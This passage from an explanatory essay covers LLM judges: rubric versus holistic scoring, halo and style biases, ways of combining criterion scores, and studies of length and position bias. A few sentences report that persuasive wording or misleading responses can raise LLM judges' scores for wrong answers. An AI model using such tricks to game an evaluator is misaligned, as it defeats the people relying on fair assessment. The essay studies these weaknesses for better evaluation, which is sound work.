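A weaker halo effect should make criterion scores more useful, but not necessarily more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine sets of material that people had already scored. These included chemistry answers, learners' essays, dialogues and health advice from chatbots. The study compared each model's scores when it judged one criterion per call, in September 2026, with its scores when it judged the whole rubric in one call, eight days later.

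Three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons. Rao and Callison-Burch found accuracy practically the same in 16 of them, meaning that any difference was probably less than five percentage points. Seven were inconclusive and four showed a difference. Two of the four favoured separate calls, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to general questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on replies from AI assistants.

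The other two results favoured the whole rubric, and only these two remained significant in the main test after correction for the number of comparisons. Both came from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English. Luna matched the human score 5.9 percentage points more often when it saw all the criteria together, and Gemini 6.1 percentage points more often. But while Luna's accuracy rose from 13 to 31 per cent on syntax, it fell from 45 to 33 per cent on cohesion. Both models had been scoring the essays too harshly and became less harsh with the whole rubric, so the gains may have come from this change rather than from distinguishing the criteria better.

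Switching between calling methods changed 24 per cent of Luna's individual verdicts, 23 per cent of DeepSeek's and 12 per cent of Gemini's. Some of this was inconsistency, since repeating an identical request on a sample of the material changed 14, 12 and 7 per cent respectively. The remaining changes largely cancelled out, so they had little effect on accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't measure halo, so a judge in their study could have produced more distinct scores without matching people more often.

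*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that models agreed with people more closely on overall marks than on separate traits, although the two kinds of mark came from different collections of essays. For separate traits, short keyword prompts generally worked better than long guidelines.

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, scoring each criterion in a separate call took about five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. The extra cost may be worth paying when the scores on individual criteria matter, as in feedback to a student. The evidence for separate calls is weaker when only the total matters.

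### Why reliable scores can still be biased

Combining several criterion scores usually gives a more reliable result than using one, because some of their random errors cancel out. A reliable result is one that would be similar if the judge scored the text again. A judge's preference for polished prose does not cancel out if it affects every criterion.

A made-up example illustrates the difference. Suppose that a judge scores a polished text on five criteria. The polish raises every score by 0.6 points, and each score also has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Each score is then

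score = quality + 0.6 + random error.

When the judge averages the five scores, the standard deviation of the random error falls from 1.0 to 0.45 (1.0 divided by the square root of 5), but the bias stays at 0.6.

The bias can even matter more after averaging. Suppose that the polished text competes with a plain one of equal quality, which gets no bonus but has random errors of the same size. An unbiased judge would choose each text half the time. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the polished text wins this often:

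| Basis of the verdict | Bias | Random error (standard deviation) | Polished text wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.6 | 1.0 | 66% |
| Average of five scores, all biased | 0.6 | 0.45 | 83% |
| Average of five scores, only one biased | 0.12 | 0.45 | 58% |

With a single score, the plain text sometimes wins because of random error. Averaging removes much of that error but leaves the bias, so the polished text wins more often. In the last row, the polish affects only one of the five scores, so averaging reduces the bias to 0.12 and makes the contest fairer. Whether averaging helps or harms therefore depends on how far the impression spreads across the criteria, which halo studies try to measure. Real cases will usually fall between the two extremes, as in the spelling experiment, where spelling errors affected most of the scores but by different amounts.

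Higher reliability does not prove that raters are less swayed by qualities other than the one they are scoring. In Lai and colleagues' study, raters who scored a single trait agreed with one another somewhat better than those who scored all four, with correlations of .47 to .55 compared with .39 to .49. They may have judged their trait more carefully, but raters can also agree because they all reward something else, such as elegant sentences.

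Repeating the judgement has the same limitation. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 judges met a common standard of reliability after one reading, and the other three needed two. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it on a 1,000-point scale. More readings would have measured each judge's severity more precisely without correcting it. If a judge is equally severe on every text, that does not change which of two texts wins, but a bonus for polish can, because only one of them receives it.

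A panel of judges also can't average out a mistake that they all make. Jev is a classifier that chooses among fixed answers without writing text. Rao and Callison-Burch collected its most confident errors on the seven sets with graded scales. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96 per cent of their verdicts on those items, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. A panel's median verdict was never reliably more accurate than the best single judge's.

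## How do criterion scores become a winner?

After scoring two speeches on several criteria, a judge still needs a rule for combining the scores to decide which side won. The rule can matter as much as the scores, because the same scores may produce different winners under different rules.

### Three rules

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If a text scores s₁ on the first criterion, s₂ on the second and so on, and the criteria have weights w₁, w₂ and so on, then

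total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and the text with the higher total wins. This is compensatory scoring, since strength on one criterion offsets weakness on another.

A gate is a criterion that a text must meet before any other criterion counts. A judge might first ask whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and reject any text that fails, however well written it is. Misjudging a criterion used as a gate can decide the contest, whereas the same mistake in a weighted sum moves the total by a few points.

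Under the remaining rule, the judge scores the arguments on each criterion and then gives a separate overall verdict. The judge may consider the scores, but no formula turns them into the verdict. The judge can therefore treat one defect as fatal, but can also act on a general impression that the criteria were supposed to exclude.

### Two debate ballots

American school debating uses all three rules. In policy debate, teams of two argue about the same proposal all year. On the *Policy Debate Ballot* (2014), the judge marks a decision for one side and separately gives each debater 18 to 30 points and a rank from 1 to 4. The judge ticks a box labelled "Low-point win?" if the winning side has fewer speaker points. *Judging Debate*, a guide from the National Speech & Debate Association, lists picking the winner before assigning points. The judge can therefore decide before scoring, but the points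 do not determine the winner in either order.

NCFCA's *Choosing a Winner*, a guide from another American league, explains why low-point wins are allowed. A less eloquent or less experienced speaker may win on the critical arguments and still deserve fewer speaker points, so judges should leave the points out of the decision. The guide also sets pass-or-fail conditions. A team that is plainly deceitful or rude should not win, and a plan outside the set topic should not get the judge's vote. Judges also consider whether the reform is needed, would work and has benefits that outweigh its disadvantages. A plan that clearly fails any one of these tests will usually lose, even if it does well on the others.

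Style can still affect the verdict when judges decide it separately from the points. NCFCA asks judges to choose the team that was "most persuasive to you" and includes clarity among the things to consider. A judge charmed by a fluent speaker can give that speaker's team both the points and the win.

World Schools debate uses a weighted sum. On the 2016 ballot in the National Speech & Debate Association's *World Schools Debate*, a main speech can earn up to 32 points for style (40 per cent), 32 for content (40 per cent) and 16 for strategy (20 per cent). A shorter reply speech can earn up to half as many. The team with more points wins, and the ballot explicitly forbids judges from choosing the lower-scoring team.

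Judges must score content "divorced from the style" and mark down a weak argument even if the other team fails to expose it. Strategy concerns whether the speaker identified the important issues and gave them enough time. A speaker who answers the right questions badly should get a poor mark for content and a good one for strategy.

Style will not affect the content score if judges follow these instructions, but the spelling experiment by Jansen and colleagues suggests that they will only partly succeed. Even if they succeeded completely, style would still affect the result, because it is meant to supply two fifths of the total. This weighting is reasonable for a public speaking competition, but it is a poor way to find out which side is right.

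### Scoring the speed-limit debate

Suppose that two debaters deliver the answers about the speed limit as World Schools speeches. One argues that the figures give no reason to credit the new limit, and the other gives the polished speech that infers "because of" from "after". For simplicity, each side gives only one speech. The judge scores them as follows:

| Criterion | Permitted range | Sound speech | Fluent speech |
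|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 24–32 | 30 | 27 |
| Style | 24–32 | 26 | 31 |
| Strategy | 12–16 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 60–80 | 70 | 72 |

This judge noticed that the fluent speech had weaker arguments and gave it 27 for content, which is "satisfactory" on the ballot's scale. The other speech got 30, which is "extremely good". Even without a halo effect, the fluent speech wins by two points, because its five-point lead in style outweighs its three-point deficit in content.

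Other rules give different results with the same scores:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| World Schools total | Fluent speech, 72 to 70 |
| Gate requiring at least 28 for content, then the total | Sound speech, the only one to pass |
| Gate requiring at least 27 for content, then the total | Fluent speech, since both pass |
| Separate overall verdict | Either, and the sound speech could take a low-point win |

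A gate based on a numerical score depends heavily on the threshold, and here a one-point change reverses the result. A yes-or-no gate on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence would avoid this problem, and the sound speech would win if the judge recognised the fallacy.

The judge could also have deducted more points for the fallacy, but the permitted range limits the deduction. The fluent speech would still win by 71 to 70 with 26 for content, tie with 25, and lose only with the minimum of 24. Even the worst argument therefore receives three quarters of the points for content.

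Changing the weights would also make the sound speech win. If strategy stays at 20 per cent, the sound speech wins once content counts for more than 50 per cent, which leaves less than 30 for style. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much good delivery it takes to make up for a bad argument.

### How spread changes a criterion's weight

The weight printed on a ballot may differ from the effective weight, which is how much a criterion affects the result in practice. If a judge gave every speaker 28 for style, style would have no effect on who wins, even though it supplies 40 per cent of the available points, because only differences between scores can separate the sides.

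One simple way to estimate effective weight uses the standard deviation of the scores a judge gives on each criterion, written σ:

effective weight of criterion k = wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + … + wₙσₙ)

On the World Schools ballot, each criterion's maximum score already reflects its weight, so each w is 1. The table compares two imaginary judges over a whole tournament.

| Criterion | Judge A: standard deviation | Judge A: effective weight | Judge B: standard deviation | Judge B: effective weight |
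|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 | 40% | 1 | 20% |
| Style | 2 | 40% | 3 | 60% |
| Strategy | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

Both judges use the same ballot. Judge B gives speakers similar scores for content but uses almost the whole range for style, so style has three times as much influence on the total as content. The formula treats the criteria as unrelated. When a halo effect makes the scores rise and fall together, it is harder to tell which criterion is moving the total.

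Spread can also decide a single debate. Another judge might agree with every content and strategy score in the speed-limit debate, and also think the fluent speech has the better style, but see a smaller gap. This judge gives the sound speech 27 for style and the fluent speech 29, instead of 26 and 31. The sound speech now wins by 71 to 70, although the two judges agree about which speech is better on each criterion.

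Organisers can correct for spread by standardising the scores, which means expressing each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the judge's average for that criterion. If Judge B gave the original scores, the sound speech leads by 3 standard deviations in content and trails by 1.67 in style. With a weight of 0.4 on each criterion, it gains 1.20 and loses 0.67, so it wins. If Judge A gave those scores, it would gain 0.60 and lose 1.00, and the fluent speech would win as before.

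Standardising scores requires enough speeches from each judge to estimate the spread of their scores. It can also mislead, because one group of speakers may really differ more in style than in content.

### Formula or judgement

A judge who gives a separate verdict combines the criteria in their head instead of using a formula such as a weighted sum. Psychologists have compared these two methods in many other fields, and the formula has usually done better.

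*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. Some years after the students were admitted, faculty members rated them from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tested how well three methods would have predicted those ratings. One was the overall rating the admissions committee had given each applicant. The other two were formulas that used only the applicant's score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college.

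| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's overall rating | .19 |
| Formula with weights estimated from the data | .38 |
| Formula with equal weights on standardised scores | .48 |

Equal weights beat the estimated ones because estimates from small samples are unstable. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases for each predictor before relying on estimated weights. The committee's figure is unreliable because its rating scale changed from year to year and only 23 of the students could be included. All the students had also passed the committee's selection, which tends to weaken correlations of this kind. But Dawes reports that a literature search found no study in which expert judgement beat a statistical formula when both used the same information.

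An experiment by Einhorn (1972), which Dawes also describes, comes closest to a verdict given after scoring. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that killed all of them. The doctors scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores for the separate features did predict survival time. Dawes concludes that people, and experts especially, "are much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

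A formula whose weights are fitted to a judge's past verdicts can be more accurate than the judge. Goldberg (1970) had 29 judges decide from personality-test results whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, and the formulas were more accurate than 26 of them. The one published exception that Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies. The officers predicted correctly for 74 per cent of firms and their formulas for 72 per cent. After Goldberg rescaled the financial data, the formulas were more accurate than most of the officers.

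The usual explanation is that a formula applies the judge's policy consistently, while context and irrelevant details distract the judge. That would help with occasional lapses, such as being carried away by one confident speaker, but not with a constant tendency to overvalue confidence, because the fitted formula would include that preference.

Applying these results to arguments raises further difficulties. Researchers could check the doctors' ratings against survival, but a debate has no such outcome unless someone knows the right answer. Dawes expects formulas to work well when a higher score on each criterion points to a better outcome, whatever the other scores are. An argument may not meet that condition, since one faulty step in its reasoning can make its other merits irrelevant. Dawes also leaves the choice of criteria to people. If the aim is to find the true answer, style belongs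 in the formula only if arguments with better style are more likely to reach true conclusions.

Scientific reviewing is a closer parallel to judging prose. The US National Institutes of Health had declined to have reviewers rate research proposals by separate criteria, saying that nobody had compared this method with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two studies that made this comparison. In the first, people at six sessions of a scientific convention rated the presentations either with one overall score or on five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed with one another more in four of the six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four and across all six sessions combined. In the second study, which used posters,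 agreement was again higher with separate criteria, but not significantly so.

These studies measured agreement, not accuracy. As with essay marks, closer agreement is not evidence that separate criteria made the raters harder to sway.

### Which criteria move a language model's verdict

An LLM judge that scores several criteria and then names a winner has to combine the scores somehow. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) investigated how the models of that time did so. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a baseline model. They changed the judge's instructions to ask for a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as an overall preference, but did not tell it how much each criterion should count.

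Three of the four judges were made by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. On average, the overall score correlated .999 with style, .963 with completeness, .881 with correctness, .727 with safety and only .114 with conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges weighted the criteria in their own way, favouring style and completeness.

The figure of .999 appears to come from comparing the scores of whole models, each based on hundreds of answers, rather than individual verdicts. The criteria were also related to one another, so style could track the overall score closely without causing it. For example, a model that writes well may also answer more completely and correctly.

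The researchers altered the best-performing model's answers and measured how much its score fell. In one version, they changed a single important fact in each answer, for example by replacing "always" with "never". For the other versions, they told a language model to rewrite the answers without changing the factual claims.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with a plain vocabulary | 8% |
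| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating in tone | 96% |

The sarcastic version is good evidence that presentation could sway an overall verdict even when the judge also had to assess correctness. Comparing it with the factual errors is less fair, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error affected one fact. A judge might also miss an error it would otherwise penalize. Every judge that gave a verdict also had the criteria, so the experiment cannot show whether listing them made the judges easier or harder to sway. All four judges have since been superseded.

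### How far the criteria explain the verdict

If an LLM judge bases its verdict on the criteria, someone who knows its criterion scores should be able to predict the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, turned this idea into a measure called schematic adherence, the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores explain. Let oᵢ be the judge's overall verdict on comparison i, and let fᵢ₁ to fᵢₖ be its scores on the k criteria. The researchers first find the weights β that best fit the equation

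oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the part of the verdict that the criteria leave unexplained. If ôᵢ is the verdict the equation predicts and ō is the average verdict, then

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

An R² of 1 means that the criteria predict every verdict exactly, and 0 means that they predict no better than guessing the average. The researchers then fit a more flexible equation, adding the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. This allows for a judge who gives credit for style only when correctness is high. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

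Four judges compared answers from Arena-Hard-Auto on the five criteria from the 2024 study. They had to briefly justify each criterion score, consider how much each criterion should count for the question, and then give a verdict on a five-point scale. "Reasoning" in the table means the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | .74 |
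| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | .48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | .39 to .40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | .29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | .10 to .13 |

For the last judge, the criteria explained little more than a tenth of the variation in verdicts. Some of the gap may be technical, because the program recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a judge's answer, which would lower the adherence of a judge that often did not follow the required format. The judges also had to weigh the criteria afresh for each question, which a single set of weights cannot capture.

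Low adherence does not prove that rhetoric swayed the judge. The part of the verdicts that the scores don't explain could come from tone, random inconsistency or a sound objection that none of the criteria covered. A judge can also be swayed by rhetoric and still have high adherence. A judge who always picked the text with the higher style score would have perfect adherence, because the equation could put all the weight on style. Adherence measures how well some set of weights explains the verdicts, even if those weights are not sensible.

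These low figures seem to conflict with the correlation of .999 from 2024, probably because they describe single verdicts rather than totals. When Feuer and colleagues combined the verdicts into a ranking of models, using the benchmark's standard method, the simpler equation explained 99.8 per cent of the variation. Errors that differ from one question to the next largely cancel over 500 questions. An equation also fits the ranking more easily because there are far fewer models than verdicts. The researchers think the ranking gives a false impression of certainty because it hides how inconsistent the underlying judgements were. Errors can't cancel in this way in a single debate, so the figures for individual verdicts are more relevant there.

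A later paper by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), treats low adherence as a bias to guard against. It converts adherence, R², into a measure of sensitivity, √(1 − R²), which is about 0.51 for an adherence of .74 and 0.95 for .10. The method then squeezes the scores together and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size is unlikely to shift the result by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings. The adjustment can show that a lead is doubtful but not which text was better, and the paper makes no claim about accuracy.

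### Changing the weights

If a judge scores a text accurately on each criterion but combines the scores badly, a formula could combine them instead, as it did with the doctors' biopsy scores. Cao, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile*. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and gave them to 21 LLM judges. Each judge chose an overall winner for each pair and, in separate queries, compared the answers on 87 attributes, including clarity, correctness and level of detail.

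The judges often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. In one case, 19 judges compared two answers about working out at home. All 19 found the same answer more specific, but eight preferred one answer and eleven preferred the other. Pairs of judges who chose different winners agreed on attributes 85.9 per cent of the time on average. The researchers counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same definite answer with the texts in either order. This excludes many close calls, so it probably raises the figure.

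Judges agreed much less often on some of the attributes that matter most in an argument. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66.0 per cent of the time, and on which was more factually accurate 64.2 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement if both judges picked each answer equally often. Different weights therefore explain only part of the disagreement, and better weights cannot correct a judge's mistake about which answer is correct.

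Cao and colleagues fitted an equation to each judge's verdicts to estimate how much weight the judge gave each attribute. The weights were stable for any one judge but varied between judges. Google's Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

The researchers then kept every attribute judgement fixed and fitted new weights for each source, using labels for which answer was supposed to be better. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. Part of this gain came from one source whose labels were easy to predict because of clear differences in style. Without that source, the gain was 3.99 percentage points.

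Cao and colleagues also compared the formula with a rubric in the prompt. For each source, they picked the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. The rubric listed these six as criteria and let the judge reach its own verdict, while the formula combined the judge's six attribute judgements using fitted weights.

| Judge | No adaptation | Six criteria in the prompt | Formula with six weights |
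|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% |

Listing the criteria in a rubric helped all four judges. The formula did better still for three of them, while the largest Qwen model did about equally well with either. The formula may have done better partly because it learned its weights from the labels, whereas the rubric didn't specify any. When both used the full training data, fine-tuning, which trains the model itself on the labels, beat a formula with all 87 weights on three of the four judges. With only 256 labels from each source, the formula did better on all four.

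A formula that agrees more closely with the labels is not necessarily less swayed by rhetoric. People labelled nine of the 17 sources and AI systems labelled two, and either may have rewarded style. In Nectar, which AI labelled, the preferred answers tended to be wordier, while in another source they tended to be less wordy. A formula with weights fitted to Nectar may therefore favour longer answers. The designer can at least see the weight on wordiness and set it to zero, although attributes such as level of detail could still give longer answers an advantage.

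## Do rubrics and checklists make language-model judges less sensitive to style?

The clearest test would be to have the same LLM judge score plain and polished versions of a text, with and without a rubric. Recent studies have each done part of this test, either removing the rubric without varying the style or varying the style but always using criteria.

### From criteria to a total

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that has a language-model judge apply a rubric. Someone first writes the criteria, which can be yes-or-no questions, ordered scales or unordered categories. Criteria for faults that should lower the score have negative weights. The software then queries the judge separately about each criterion. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a reason of one or two sentences.

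Finally, the software counts each "met" as 1 and each "unmet" as 0, takes the weighted sum and divides it by the sum of the positive weights. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the software sets it to the nearer of the two.

The table applies this method to the two answers in the speed-limit example, using an invented rubric. The last column shows what happens if the judge makes two mistakes about the long answer.

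| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer | Long answer, misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| Draws a conclusion from the figures for similar towns | 4 | Met | Unmet | Met |
| Explains how a lower limit could prevent injuries | 2 | Unmet | Met | Met |
| Infers the cause from the order of events alone | −3 | Unmet | Met | Unmet |
| Score | | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0/7 = 0 | 7/7 = 1 |

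A careful judge scores the short answer clearly higher. But the long answer mentions the neighbouring towns, and a judge might mistake that for a comparison. If the judge also misses the fallacy, the long answer gets full marks. The rubric protects the score from the influence of style only to the extent that the judge's individual verdicts are right. The rubric's writer had also worked out in advance that the comparison with similar towns settles the question.

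Individual verdicts are often wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Google's Gemini-3-Flash matched human graders on 78.0 per cent of 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' chemistry answers, or 80.7 per cent when the prompt included five graded examples. They also had two models apply 931 criteria to research reports written by AI systems. The models disagreed on 14 to 15 per cent of verdicts about listing items or going into depth, but on 27.9 per cent of verdicts about critical analysis, the category that covers most criteria for judging an argument.

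### Exam answers with and without a rubric

Exam grading provides the best evidence in favour of rubrics. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, took 24 open-ended questions from national exams in Taiwan. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, then graded all six sets of answers at the same three levels. The rubric for each question was the official answer and the grading criteria, as far as the exam board had published them. As a check, the models also graded blank sheets, which always received 0, and the official answers, which averaged 0.990 out of 1.

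Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation between length and score of .60 to .74, depending on the judge. Lin concludes that longer answers did better because they covered more of the rubric, and that the judges did not reward length itself. A comparison of the two models is evidence against a length bias. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores differed by only 0.007. At high effort, Luna's short answers outscored Sonnet's long ones by 0.055. Luna's scores also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with greater effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

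That explanation is plausible, but Lin did not vary length on its own. One model wrote all the long answers and the other wrote all the short ones. If the content of Sonnet's answers was slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference. Lin also did not look for length bias in judges without a rubric, so the experiment can't show that the rubric prevented it.

Lin did test other effects of removing the rubric. For 12 of the questions, the judges graded the answers again, first without the criteria and then without the criteria or the official answer. The table gives the reliability of the scores, measured as the share of their variation that came from differences between answers rather than between judges.

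| What the judge received | Reliability | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | .880 | – |
| Official answer only | .888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | .628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria had almost no effect as long as the judges had the official answer. Without either, reliability fell sharply and scores rose. The scores still separated the answers as well as before on a mathematics question, which a judge can solve unaided, but on questions where a judge could check an answer only against the official one, the spread of scores fell to between 30 and 36 per cent of its original size. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because judges now had to work out the right answer themselves. With the full rubric, low-effort judges had given much the same scores as high-effort ones, and more capable models had graded no more reliably.

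An open dispute has no official answer to give the judge. The speed-limit debate, for example, is supposed to settle whether the lower limit caused the fall in injuries. A rubric for such a debate can contain only criteria, and in Lin's experiment the criteria made no measurable difference.

This does not prove that criteria are useless without an official answer, because Lin never tested that combination on nine of the 12 questions. The other three were writing tasks with criteria but no official answer, and they are closer to an open dispute. On these tasks, the judges gave all six essays scores within 0.04 of one another, with or without the criteria, one set of which described 26 score levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from bad. Lin notes that only human graders could settle this, and none took part in the study.

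### Checklists

A checklist written for one question might partly replace an official answer, since its items can state what a good response should contain. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had GPT-4o write such checklists by six methods and gave them to eight judges, all models from 2024 or early 2025. The judges chose the better of two responses in one task and scored a single response from 1 to 5 in the other. The researchers measured how closely the judges' results agreed with human labels.

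One study compared using no checklist, using one every time, and using one selectively. For selective use, a judge first assessed each case ten times without a checklist and received one only if its verdicts conflicted. Eight judges and six kinds of checklist gave 48 combinations for each task. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 when the judges compared two responses, and in none when they scored a single response.

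Checklists generally helped more in comparisons than in scoring. In comparisons, six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist. In scoring, the simplest kind of checklist produced the lowest agreement for half of the judges, lower than using no checklist. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge and task.

The comparisons came from LLMBar, a collection that includes responses designed to mislead LLM judges, so some of the improvement may come from judges being misled less often by attractive but wrong responses. But we can't tell from agreement with people which mistakes a checklist prevented. In the scoring task, the human experts agreed only moderately with one another (correlations of .353 on easy instructions and .519 on hard ones). Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many items that did not improve agreement resembled criteria people had written.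 They suggest that inconsistent human scores may partly explain this.

### The same research ideas in different styles

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from published research papers and had a language model rewrite each one in several styles while keeping the content the same. Some versions were wordier, some were more confident, and others stressed how new or useful the idea was. Two annotators checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that about 93 per cent kept the scientific substance. The researchers also made versions with worse content by removing the support for an idea or adding a flaw in its logic.

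The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues measured the effect of style by how far the score for a styled version differed, in either direction, from the score for a neutral paraphrase. If J is the judge's score, this comes to

style effect = average of |J(styled version) − J(paraphrase)|

over all the ideas and criteria. They also counted how often a plainly written strong idea scored higher than a weak idea in persuasive language. A tie counted as a failure.

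Each judge scored the ideas both with ordinary instructions and with a prompt to consider how style might be influencing its judgment. The table shows the results for four general-purpose models without background literature.

| Judge | Style effect | With the prompt | Strong plain idea wins | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.665 | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.484 | 63% | 85% |
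| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.257 | 75% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 1.325 | 1% | 18% |

The prompt did not reliably help. It reduced the effect of style on DeepSeek-V3.2, but that judge chose the stronger idea less often. The larger Qwen model had the opposite result. Ji and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of background literature. Across all three settings, the average style effect was 0.566 without the prompt and 0.581 with it. The strong but plainly written idea won 55.4 per cent of the time without the prompt and 57.1 per cent with it.

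Style changed clarity scores most, by an average of 1.185 points. Some of that change may be fair, because a wordy or grandiose version can be harder to follow. The change of 0.702 points in feasibility is harder to justify, because a confident tone does not make an experiment easier to carry out. As in the experiment with spelling errors, the criterion closest to presentation changed most, but criteria that should not depend on presentation changed too.

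A more specific warning worked better. Ji and colleagues trained a small model to identify each text's style and tell the judge what to disregard, such as wordiness. With this help, the strong plain idea won 89.9 per cent of the time. The average style effect fell only to 0.501, so the judges had mainly become better at recognising weak content. When a large general-purpose model wrote the warnings instead, the strong idea won almost as often, but the style effect rose to 0.999. The researchers suggest that the judges were overcorrecting.

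The style effect includes some ordinary inconsistency, because a judge might also score two neutral paraphrases differently. It measures the size of score differences but not their direction, so it does not show that polished versions generally scored higher. Every judge used the same five criteria, so the study can't show whether a single overall verdict would have been more or less sensitive to style. It does show that separate criteria did not eliminate these judges' sensitivity to style.

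Even a single strict criterion does not always keep style from affecting scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording could raise LLM judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions when correctness was the only criterion.

### Is length still a problem?

One large evaluation suggests that LLM judges now have little bias towards length, even without separate criteria. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026 to choose the better answer in each pair from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions for chatbots. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below .011 for every judge.

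If this result holds elsewhere, rubrics have much less length bias to remove than older studies suggest. Norman and colleagues argue that the problem has shrunk considerably over the past two generations of models. But they warn against generalising, because they used one prompt for comparing answers, one measure of bias and one set of questions. They switched off the extended reasoning that some models normally do before answering.

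Their own figures are another reason for caution. GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, both from spring 2024, had correlations of only .003 and .008. If models that old already showed almost no bias, recent improvements cannot explain the low figures, and the choice of questions, prompt or measure may matter more. As in the exam study, weaker content in the longer answers could also have hidden a preference for length.

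Even a judge with no preference for long answers may fail to notice when an answer is too long, so a rubric criterion such as "the answer is no longer than it needs to be" may not control length. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with 100 artificial conversations between a user and a chatbot. Gemini-3-Flash classified the length of each reply, among other things. It identified 70 per cent of the replies labelled too brief in the reference data, but only 14 per cent of those labelled too wordy.

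A judge like this would rarely deduct points for wordiness, whatever the rubric said. The test covered only one judge and measured whether it recognised wordiness, not whether it rewarded it. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, although a second round of annotation on half of the conversations broadly agreed with the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their software has no specific protection against a preference for long answers.

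Length is only one part of style. Ji and colleagues tested rewrites that changed confidence and emphasis as well as length, and found sizeable effects in models from the same period as Norman's newer judges. Both results can be right if newer judges are less sensitive to word count but still respond to how a text presents its claims.

### Biases that come from the rubric

A rubric can also introduce errors unrelated to the text. When a rubric describes five score levels, the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question and may favour an option because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this with six openly available models. They listed the five levels in ten orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position preference would choose each position 20 per cent of the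 time.

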